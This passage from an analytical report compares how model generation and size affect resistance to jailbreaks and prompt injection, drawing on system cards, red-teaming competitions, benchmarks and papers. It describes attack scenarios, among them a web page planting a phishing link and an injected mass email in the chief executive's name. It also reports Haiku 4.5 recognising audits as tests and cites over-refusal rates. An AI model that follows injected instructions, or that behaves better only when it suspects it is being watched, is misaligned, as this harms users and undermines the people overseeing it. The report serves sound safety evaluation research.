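These gaps are small, and the card gives neither margins of error nor the number of test cases. If the cases were independent, distinguishing 7.5% from 8.9% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 cases per model, and distinguishing 6.6% from 9.4% would take about 700. The surprising difference between Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 on MCP would take only about 250, so it is the least likely of these gaps to be noise.

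The two old models are also not really from one generation. Haiku 3.5 dates from autumn 2024 and Sonnet 4 from May 2025, so c includes about half a year of changes in training as well as the difference in size. During that time, Anthropic may have made its models more willing to act on what they read in tool results, which would make them more useful as agents and easier to hijack.

Anthropic had also trained Haiku 3.5 on adversarial examples to make it resist prompt injection, according to an October 2024 model card quoted by Willison. But the card defined prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, which is closer to what this report calls a jailbreak, so it is unclear how much this training helped against instructions hidden in an email. Haiku 3.5 may also have been less able to carry out the attacker's instructions, since it was the only one of the four models that couldn't operate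 a computer through its screen.

That limitation kept Haiku 3.5 out of the third injection test, which covered computer use. Without Anthropic's filters, attacks succeeded more often against Haiku 4.5 (27.8%) than against Sonnet 4 (25.7%) or Sonnet 4.5 (22.0%). With the filters on, Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 7.6% compared with 17.4% for each of the Sonnets.

### The automated audit of Haiku 4.5

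Anthropic also ran a broad automated audit. One model played the user, wrote the system prompt and invented tool results, and it could rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Another instance then graded the 830 transcripts for behaviors such as cooperation with misuse, obedience to harmful system prompts and deception of users. Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score of any Claude model so far, slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and far ahead of Haiku 3.5.

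In 9% of the transcripts, however, Haiku 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested. That was more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1, even though Anthropic had filtered the scenarios for realism. In an earlier version without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was more than seven times that of Opus 4.1. Since a model may behave better when it suspects a test, this weakens the comparison between the two. Anthropic was confident that Haiku 4.5 had improved on most earlier models, but not that it was better than Sonnet 4.5. It also declined to publish full results from three more elaborate scenarios, including one about blackmail, because Haiku 4.5 so often recognized them as tests.

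The audit's main score combines misuse by users with bad behaviour that the model starts itself. It can't replace a jailbreak test, and it doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

### Sonnet 5 against the larger models

The same kind of audit produced a different result in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted browser injections much better than the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's system card, Sonnet 5 was less aligned than recent models from the larger Opus and Mythos classes and less resistant to attempts at misuse, although it improved on Sonnet 4.6 in both respects. It was more easily led than Sonnet 4.6 by harmful system prompts and by replies that the auditor had begun for it, but Anthropic notes that the rates were still low.

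Sonnet 5 resisted instructions hidden by third parties better than Opus 4.8 did, but it was less resistant to attacks from its own users. This may be because a model can learn a fairly simple rule about where legitimate instructions come from, while judging a user's intentions takes broader understanding, which larger models tend to have more of. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

On plain harmful requests, the order depended on the system prompt. The first two columns below give the share of harmful answers, and the last two the share of harmless requests refused:

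| | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Over-refusals, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 1.71% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Sonnet 5 was the worst of the three without a system prompt but the best with the one Anthropic uses on its website, and the differences are larger than the margins of error. Most of its extra harmful answers came from conversations about illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The website's prompt largely fixed this, but Sonnet 5 then refused almost three times as many harmless requests as Opus 4.8. Like Haiku 4.5 in the coding test, it responded strongly to safety instructions. Ranking models without a system prompt can therefore give the reverse of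 their order on the website.

Sonnet 5, the newer and smaller model, and Opus 4.8, the older and larger one, performed about equally in conversations designed to draw out harmful help on child safety topics. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately in 88% of the conversations and Opus 4.8 in 89%. Both reached 96% with the website's system prompt.

Another four-cell comparison comes from a test of injections in computer use. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and the models used reasoning but had no extra filters. The figure for Opus 5 comes from a later report by Anthropic, which repeats the same score for Sonnet 5:

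| | Smaller tier | Larger tier |
|---|---|---|
| Old generation | Sonnet 4.6: 12.0% | Opus 4.8: 7.14% |
| New generation | Sonnet 5: 2.25% | Opus 5: 0.18% |

Here b is −1.78 and c is −0.57, so both newer training and larger size were associated with fewer successful attacks. The attacker's odds were about 3.3 times lower against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 4.8. The value of d differs greatly between the two tests, at −1.97 here and +2.21 in the browser test. In computer use, the larger model of the new generation was much harder to attack than the smaller one, while in the browser test it was slightly easier. The exact value of d here is unreliable because there were only 14 scenarios and five successful attacks on Opus 5.

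Sonnet 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, the older large model, also depended on reasoning. With reasoning off, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 6.04%, nearly the same as Opus 4.8's 6.21%. In the browser test, turning reasoning off hardly affected Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied at 0.19% overall in the prize contest, but their results showed a similar split by category. Sonnet 5 did better on coding (0.1% against 0.41%) and worse on tool use (0.35% against 0%), and the two were level on computer use. Even when a newer small model matches an older large one overall, it may have weaknesses that the larger one doesn't.

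### Haiku 5.5 and malicious requests

Claude Haiku 5.5 arrived in October 2026, almost a year after Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, it refused many more openly malicious requests than its predecessor, both as a coding agent and when operating a computer:

| Malicious requests refused | Claude Code | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
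| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |

Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of the permitted coding requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. It refused slightly more malicious requests than Opus 5.5 on both tests. The coding test has 61 malicious requests, each run ten times, so a gap of 3.3 points equals two requests. The computer use test has 112 tasks, so a gap of 3.1 points equals between three and four tasks.

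These results are hard to compare with those for older large models because Anthropic keeps changing its tests. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 refused 0.02% of harmless requests. A year later, Pogorelec reported a figure of 3.05% for the same model, this time with the website's system prompt and after Anthropic had revised its tests. Haiku 5.5's rate of 0.82% is almost three-quarters lower than the newer figure but about 40 times the older one, so a comparison with the older figure would make a fall in over-refusal look like a large rise.

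The agent tests seem more stable. Haiku 4.5's refusal rate on malicious coding requests changed by less than three points between the two cards, even though the number of requests rose from 49 to 61. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% on a test of the same size, well above Haiku 5.5's 84.3%. It also helped with fewer of the permitted requests (94.84%). On the computer tasks, Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%, about one task fewer than Haiku 5.5. On plain malicious requests, then, Haiku 5.5 was clearly behind the older Opus 4.8 in coding and about level with it on computer tasks.

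Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious coding requests than Haiku 4.5, while Opus 5.5 refused fewer than Opus 4.8, so the two new models refused at similar rates. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5.5 also gave more help with permitted security work than any other model tested. The similar refusal rates are better evidence of how Anthropic chose to balance refusing malicious requests against helping with permitted work than of how model size affects refusal.

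### Haiku 5.5 in longer conversations

Conversation tests come closer to measuring jailbreak resistance, and Haiku 5.5's results on them were mixed. In the elections test, a simulated user tried over several messages to get the model to break Anthropic's rules, for example by producing false information about how to vote. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations without a system prompt, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5. With the website's system prompt, the figures were 98% for Haiku 5.5 and 87% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5's results were the best of any recent model tested, including larger ones.

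Pogorelec also reported improvements on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, but a decline on weapons when the model had no system prompt. Successful jailbreaks could do the most damage on weapons, so this decline counts heavily against any general claim that Haiku 5.5 is more resistant. Anthropic's website prompt also can't protect developers who build on the model without a system prompt.

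Anthropic found almost the reverse pattern when it compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse on tracking, surveillance and influence operations. So two new models, released within weeks of each other and with similar descriptions of their training, moved in opposite directions on the same broad topics. Whatever their training has in common did not give both models a general resistance to persuasion.

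### Haiku 5.5 and prompt injection

Against prompt injection, the improvement in the small tier was enormous. On the Gray Swan benchmark, these are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, with the models in order of release:

| | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% |

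The attacker's odds of success were about 65 times lower against Haiku 5.5 than against Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 is the more capable model, so inability to carry out the attacks is unlikely to explain the drop. Newer training accounts for nearly all of the small tier's progress. Even so, Haiku 5.5 only came close to Opus 4.8, an older large model, and remained behind Opus 5. The attacker's odds were also more than seven times higher against Haiku 5.5 than against Opus 5.5.

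The result for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reported that no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The zero success rate appears to be for Anthropic's products with their filters on, since attacks on the model alone succeeded 3.70% of the time.

Haiku 5.5 compares much better with Opus 4.8 on the test with Gray Swan's automated attacker. Anthropic reports that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in either coding or computer use. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of attempts succeeded in coding and 19% in computer use. In the June card, the rates for Opus 4.8 with reasoning were 7.03% and 7.14%, about 70 times the upper limit for Haiku 5.5. Part of that difference may be because the attacker was trained on earlier Claude models.

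The two tests' results differ most for computer use. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 1.5% of the time. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the figure for Haiku 5.5 was 24.4% in computer use, compared with 0.2% in coding and 4.0% in tool use. The tests used different scenarios, and the benchmark's attacks were written by people, while the other test's were generated by a program. Anthropic's training may have covered the program's style of attack better. GPT-5.6 Luna similarly resisted OpenAI's automated attacker very well but did badly on the Gray Swan benchmark. A near-perfect score against one attacker is weak evidence of resistance to another, particularly for a small model.

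## Independent tests across many commercial models

Developers decide which results to publish, and they often train a model against the same kind of attacker they later test it with. Independent testers have less reason to favour any one model, and they run the same attacks on models from many companies. But they usually have to test a commercial model through its public service, with whatever filters the company has added.

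How well a test separates the effects of training and size depends partly on whether it measures the model alone or the whole product, and whether testers adapted their attacks to each model or used one fixed set on all of them. A fixed set treats every model alike, but it can be easier to resist for models built after the attacks were written.

### How the b3 benchmark works

Bazinska and colleagues, including researchers at the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, built the b3 benchmark to compare the language models inside AI agents. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and each call contains all the information the model needs for that step. The benchmark therefore tests only the call in which an attack reaches the model, rather than simulating the whole agent.

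The benchmark has ten scenarios. In one, a travel planner reads a web page designed to get a phishing link into the itinerary. In another, someone tries to make a company's messaging assistant email all employees in the chief executive's name. The attack is in outside material in six scenarios and comes from the user in the other four. Only one scenario, in which a user tries to make a mental-health chatbot swear, is mainly about forbidden content. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to prompt injection and to users who break a developer's rules, and it has little bearing on whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

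Each scenario has three levels of defence. The first has a system prompt with minimal security rules. The second has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, a larger amount of harmless text around the attack. The third uses the basic prompt again but adds a judge as a second line of defence. The model under attack is also the judge, so a weak model gets a weak judge.

The attacks came from an online game in which 947 players tried to break the ten agents. The game randomly assigned each player one of seven models: Mistral Large, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. After each attempt, players got feedback and a score out of 100, and they could move up a level if they scored above 75. They wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75.

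Bazinska and colleagues then tried every successful attack on all seven models and kept the seven attacks with the highest average score for each scenario and level. That left 210 attacks, about one in a thousand. These averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the team released publicly. The players adapted their attacks to seven models, but the benchmark tests every model on the same 210.

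Fixed formulas score each response by comparing it with what the attacker wanted. When the goal is to extract hidden instructions, for example, the score is (r − 0.1) / 0.9, where r is the share of the instructions' words that the response repeats in the same order. The subtraction allows for the few words any two texts have in common. A response that repeats 60% of the words in order scores 0.56.

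Each scenario has 21 attacks, each run five times at each of the three levels. Ten scenarios therefore produce 3,150 responses per model. The model's vulnerability score is the average score across those responses, and lower is better. It is similar to an attack success rate, but a score of 0.3 could mean either that three in ten attacks worked completely or that every attack was 30% successful.

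Commercial models' scores may reflect safeguards that the company applies to its API, while the open-weight models ran without any such safeguards. The benchmark also doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Size, reasoning and age in b3

Size had no meaningful effect when models answered without reasoning. Bazinska and colleagues compared different sizes within six families, and the larger models were no more secure than the smaller ones and occasionally less so. With reasoning on, the larger models had a modest advantage. These are the vulnerability scores with reasoning for four of the families:

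| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano: 0.38 | mini: 0.31 | GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite: 0.53 | Flash: 0.50 | Pro: 0.36 |
| Claude 4 | no model | Sonnet 4: 0.25 | Opus 4: 0.31 |
| gpt-oss | 20b: 0.45 | no model | 120b: 0.44 |

Bazinska and colleagues found that size helped most among the smallest models. That is true of GPT-5, where going from nano to mini helped more than going from mini to the full model. In the Gemini family, however, the two smaller models performed about equally and Pro did far better. Opus 4 did worse than the smaller Sonnet 4. Only the gpt-oss models in the table have published sizes, and a roughly sixfold increase in parameters improved their score by just 0.01.

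Thirteen models took the test twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off or at its lowest setting. Most were more secure with reasoning on. Only the tiniest, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were less secure. Brief reasoning was not the cause, since GPT-5 nano averaged 3,656 reasoning tokens per request, compared with 2,528 for GPT-5 and 1,548 for GPT-5 mini. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that reasoning improves security only in models above a certain size. If they are right, size affects security indirectly, through whether reasoning helps, and a tiny new model could be more secure than an old large one with reasoning off but less secure with it on.

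The most secure model was a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning came second and Haiku 4.5 without reasoning third. Grok 4 ranked below them with a score of 0.20, so Haiku 4.5 must have scored about 0.20 or lower in both modes. Anthropic's older, larger models were well behind, even with reasoning: 0.25 for Sonnet 4, 0.27 for Opus 4.1, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.31 for Opus 4.

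Opus 4's larger size may explain part of Haiku 4.5's lead over it, since Opus 4 also lost to Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both beat all four older models, which suggests that training changed between the generations. The choice of attacks is unlikely to explain the newer models' lead. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet among these models had been a target in the game, and the ranking stayed the same when Bazinska and colleagues excluded from each model's score the attacks that came from it.

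The result is reversed for xAI's models. Grok 4 Fast, which is newer and cheaper than Grok 4, scored 0.25, while Grok 4 scored 0.20.

b3 includes three of the four OpenAI models needed to compare generation and size. The old small model, o4-mini, scored 0.40, the new small one, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.31, and the new large one, GPT-5, scored 0.28. If these scores are treated as success rates, the newer generation lowers the score by 0.39 on the logit scale and the larger size lowers it by 0.14. The old large model, o3, was not tested, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 mini had overtaken it. GPT-5 mini with reasoning on did beat GPT-5.1, a newer flagship, with reasoning off.

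Across all the models, newer ones were only slightly more secure, and Bazinska and colleagues warn that the period was short and the data limited. General ability as an agent predicted security better than size did, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two most capable models, ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

The exact order of the models is somewhat uncertain because the benchmark's margins of error cover variation between repeated runs of the same attacks, but not the choice of attacks. To check how much that choice matters, Bazinska and colleagues had a language model rewrite the attacks for ten new scenarios and then rewrite them again for the original ones. The rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means identical, was 0.75 for the new scenarios and 0.57 for the twice-rewritten attacks. About one in ten random orderings would match the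 original order at least as well as the twice-rewritten attacks did. Another reason for caution is that Haiku 4.5 did very badly on the newer Gray Swan benchmark.

### The Gray Swan competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest independent test of this kind, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes to anyone who could make AI agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker had to get it to reveal another patient's records. The attackers did not know which model they were facing, but they saw its responses immediately and could adapt.

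About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, more than 62,000 in total, and every model broke every rule at least once. The average success rate per session was 12.7%, with 5.7% for attacks directly from the user and 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material.

Zou and colleagues turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. They selected 4,700 attacks, taking up to five strong ones for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on 19 models. With a single attempt, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Comparisons between models are therefore informative only when the number of attempts is low.

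Competitors adapted their attacks as they went, while the benchmark replays old ones. Both tested the model inside a simulated agent. Zou and colleagues ran the benchmark through public APIs, so the results would also reflect any filters the providers applied there.

Zou and colleagues found little connection between robustness and size. They describe GPT-4.5 as ten times larger than GPT-4o and much more capable, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were so many exceptions that they see minimal or no consistent correlation between capability and robustness.

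One of those exceptions involves o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models of successive generations that were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. o4-mini was presumably more robust, since o3-mini was among the models most vulnerable to attacks developed against other models. Neither size tier nor capability can easily explain the difference, which leaves training. However, o4-mini had not been in the competition, so none of the benchmark's attacks came from people trying to break it.

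The five-percentage-point gap reported earlier between the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro came from testing one attack in at most 44 scenarios, so it reflects a difference of only about two scenarios.

Release date made little or no difference across the models in the benchmark, while developers' own tests show large improvements between generations. Both results can be true, because a correlation across companies can hide progress within each of them. Suppose one company cuts its attack success rate from 10% to 5%, and another, whose models all come out later, cuts its own from 40% to 20%. Both have halved the rate, but in order of release the rates are 10%, 5%, 40% and 20%, which looks like no progress. The models Zou and colleagues tested also date from before mid-2025, so their data cannot show the effect of the adversarial training that OpenAI credits for its improvements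 in 2026.

The competition and b3 produced different results on reasoning. Zou and colleagues found that reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and that longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning usually helps, and their finding is better supported because they had many more direct comparisons. The attacks may also have differed, since some of the most common ones in the competition imitated a model's own reasoning.

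Attacks often transferred between models, especially related ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Attacks that worked on a robust model also tended to work on less robust ones. If models from one developer share weaknesses across generations and sizes, then their shared training partly determines how easy they are to attack.

### Rankings from late 2026

Newer models appear in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 is a security vendor, and its CASI index rates how well models hold up against common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with higher scores being better. These are the Anthropic and OpenAI models in a recent top ten, apart from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

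| | CASI score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.15 |

Haiku 5.5, a new small model, scored slightly higher than Opus 5, an older large one. This is hard to credit to newer training, because Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored lower than their predecessors. Haiku 5.5 also beat the two larger models of its own generation, and Sonnet 5 beat Opus 5. Within Anthropic's range, the smaller model usually did better on this index, regardless of generation. OpenAI's pair showed the opposite, as GPT-6 Luna scored about four points below GPT-5.4, an older flagship.

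Most of these gaps are small, and a single index for jailbreaks and injections can hide a model's weakness to one of them. Common attacks are also unlikely to be tailored to each model. F5 has to reach these models through their developers' services, so filters could also affect the scores.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to a pure jailbreak test. It measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan collects attacks in its public competitions and keeps the benchmark questions private, so that they don't end up in training data. The results for three models from November 2026 allow a comparison of two tiers from the same generation:

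| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (flagship) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (cheaper) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The attacker's odds of success were about 1.7 times higher against Sol than against Astra on chemical weapons, and 1.1 times higher on biological ones. Both differences are smaller than the gap between either model and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. However, the test measures the safeguards of the whole product rather than the model alone, and OpenAI and Google may well use different filters.

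Gray Swan's latest competition ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and tested 24 models against live attackers. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Terra was the middle tier of the GPT-5.6 family, below the flagship Sol. If Terra is still the middle tier in GPT-6.1, the most robust model in the competition was not from its developer's largest tier.

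### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. One of the index's five evaluations, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether a model keeps refusing under common jailbreak techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and excludes subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

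Each model gets harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topics. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. A model that refuses everything can't get the top score, which is an improvement on b3. But a high overall score could still come mainly from refusing plain harmful requests. Haiku 3.5 was the best of Anthropic's models at refusing those and one of the easiest to mislead over a long conversation, so only the adversarial part of the index is good evidence about jailbreaks.

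To simulate what a motivated attacker would encounter, Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with any filters on, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This suits someone choosing a model, but it makes the index less suitable for comparing the effects of training and size. Even two models from one developer may have different filters, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna apparently do, so a lower score for the smaller one would not necessarily mean that the model itself was weaker. The adversarial evaluation also uses common techniques, so it gives little indication of how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

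### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, define a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together.

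| | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends on how rare they are and how much each attempt costs. Against Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal. None of the 1,000 combinations worked reliably against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the true share could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence, so the costs for these two models are only lower limits.

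All four models are flagships, so the leaderboard provides no direct evidence about small models. However, the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold, which shows that robustness can vary widely within the same tier. Flagship status alone therefore does not explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were harder to break.

Timm and colleagues also tested some older flagships. Grok 4.5 was not a clear improvement on Grok 4.3. It had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that experts had found in the older model, but it had about as many universal jailbreaks or more in every other area. Experts found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so a new small model from Anthropic or OpenAI could at best have tied with the old large one on this test.

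The leaderboard measures whole products. Their safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These safeguards can make a large difference. In OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards, 94.2% of the high-risk biology attacks succeeded. The attacks were different, so this result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, but a product that resists every attack in one test can contain a model that is easy to break.

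Every model on the leaderboard faced the same fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that keep adjusting an attack in response to a particular model, and their experts did not tailor combinations to individual targets. Even so, the experts' attacks were far more effective, with the share that were universal rising from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more determined attacker might well find universal jailbreaks in the other two models too.

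Dollar figures would also need careful handling if FAR.AI extended the leaderboard to small models, because attackers pay for every query and small models are much cheaper to query. If universal jailbreaks were equally rare in two models but one cost a tenth as much to query, the cheaper model could appear up to ten times easier to break. The share of attacks that are universal would be a fairer measure for comparing models of different sizes.

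## Correlations across open-weight models with published sizes

With open-weight models, researchers can use a model's actual size instead of its tier. S in the four-cell formula can then be the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count rather than 0 or 1, so c becomes the change in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in size.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports how often Qwen2.5 models of different sizes complied with dangerous biology requests when nobody used a jailbreak:

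| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 74% | 75% | 43% | 20% | 21% |

Between the smallest and largest models, c averages −1.10, so the odds of compliance fell to about a third with each tenfold increase in size. The decline was uneven, and compliance barely changed between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters or between 32 and 72 billion. These results are also for plain requests, which are a poor guide to jailbreak resistance, as with Haiku 3.5.

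A published size can be ambiguous because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models in *JailBound* and found an average attack success rate of 27.0% for this one, compared with 37.9% for the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 63.4% for the 9-billion one. Among these three, robustness increases with total parameters but not with parameters in use, since the model that uses the fewest is the most robust.

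### Fifty-nine small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, one of which was asking the question directly. They counted every harmful answer as a successful attack, even if the model would have given it without a jailbreak.

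To relate the results to size, they used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares the models' ranking by size with their ranking by attack success rate. It is +1 if the larger of any two models always has the higher rate, −1 if the larger always has the lower rate, and near 0 if there is no consistent tendency. A positive ρ means that larger models tended to be easier to attack. Squaring ρ gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for.

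For the average over all 12 methods, ρ was +0.11, which is not statistically significant, and size accounted for about 1% of the variation. However, larger models did worse against two jailbreaks written in meaningful language, for which ρ was +0.44 and +0.50 and size accounted for 19% and 25% of the variation. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger models understand such prompts better.

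They ran the same analysis for the amount of training data and for scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These are the correlations with attack success for four of the methods:

| | Training data | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Attack that adds meaningless text | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Attack spread over several messages | +0.14 | +0.54 |
| Attack with an elaborate written prompt | +0.15 | +0.55 |

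Models trained on more data better resisted the two simple methods but not the two sophisticated ones. More knowledgeable models also better resisted the simple methods, but they were more vulnerable to the sophisticated methods.

It is unclear whether the extra data itself helped, because a developer that can afford more data can probably also afford more safety training. Models trained on more data also did not always resist attacks better. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was trained on 9 trillion tokens and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini on only 3.3 trillion, but the average attack success rate was 39.3% for the Llama model and 33.0% or 36.6% for Phi-3 mini, depending on the version.

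### How pooling hides trends within families

As with release dates across companies, a single correlation across 15 families can hide opposite trends inside them. Here are five of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, including a larger StableLM model that they added for comparison:

| | Average attack success | Rank by size | Rank by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 35.0% | 1 | 1 |
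| SmolLM 360M | 51.2% | 2 | 2 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 68.0% | 3 | 5 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 58.5% | 4 | 4 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 51.4% | 5 | 3 |

When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here n is 5 and Σd² is 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/120, or +0.60. That makes it look as if larger models are generally easier to attack. It is true of SmolLM, but the larger StableLM model was the more robust one.

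Families also differ in overall robustness. The Llama 3.2 models averaged 29% to 39%, while the H2O-Danube models averaged 51% to 63%. Gaps this wide between developers can easily hide an effect of size.

Another problem is that the 59 models are not independent observations. Seven are versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, so size can't explain why their average rates range from 25.7% to 58.8%.

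Other models of equal size also differed greatly. The rate for the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM rose from 41.7% to 60.5% after an extra training stage on preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that such training can reward helpfulness at the expense of refusals. Among three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 models, the rate was 28.9% for DeepSeek's own version, but 6.7% and 1.6% for the two whose training examples included reasoning about safety. The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of that improvement may have come from refusing too much.

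### An attack that favours smaller models

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) found that the larger members of the Llama, Gemma and Phi families were easier to attack than the smaller ones. On three sets of 50 harmful requests, the larger models' attack success rates were higher by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points, or four to six more requests per set. The averages also count GPT-4o as a larger model, although OpenAI has not published its size.

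Sachdeva and colleagues devised the attack, which relies on the target's ability to reason. They think larger models are more vulnerable to it because these models are better at following its instructions. Larger models might well resist a different attack better than smaller ones do.

The same experiment included two generations of Llama at nearly the same size. Averaged over the three sets, the attack worked 37% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 67% of the time against the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so the odds of success were about 3.5 times as high against the newer model. Both models refused almost every request when asked plainly, so the newer model's weakness was specific to the jailbreak. In this case, the difference between generations was larger than the average difference between sizes.

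### The capability gap

Other evidence suggests that more capable models, which are often larger, are harder to break. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so they would agree to attack, then tested them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The analysis used the most successful method for each pairing.

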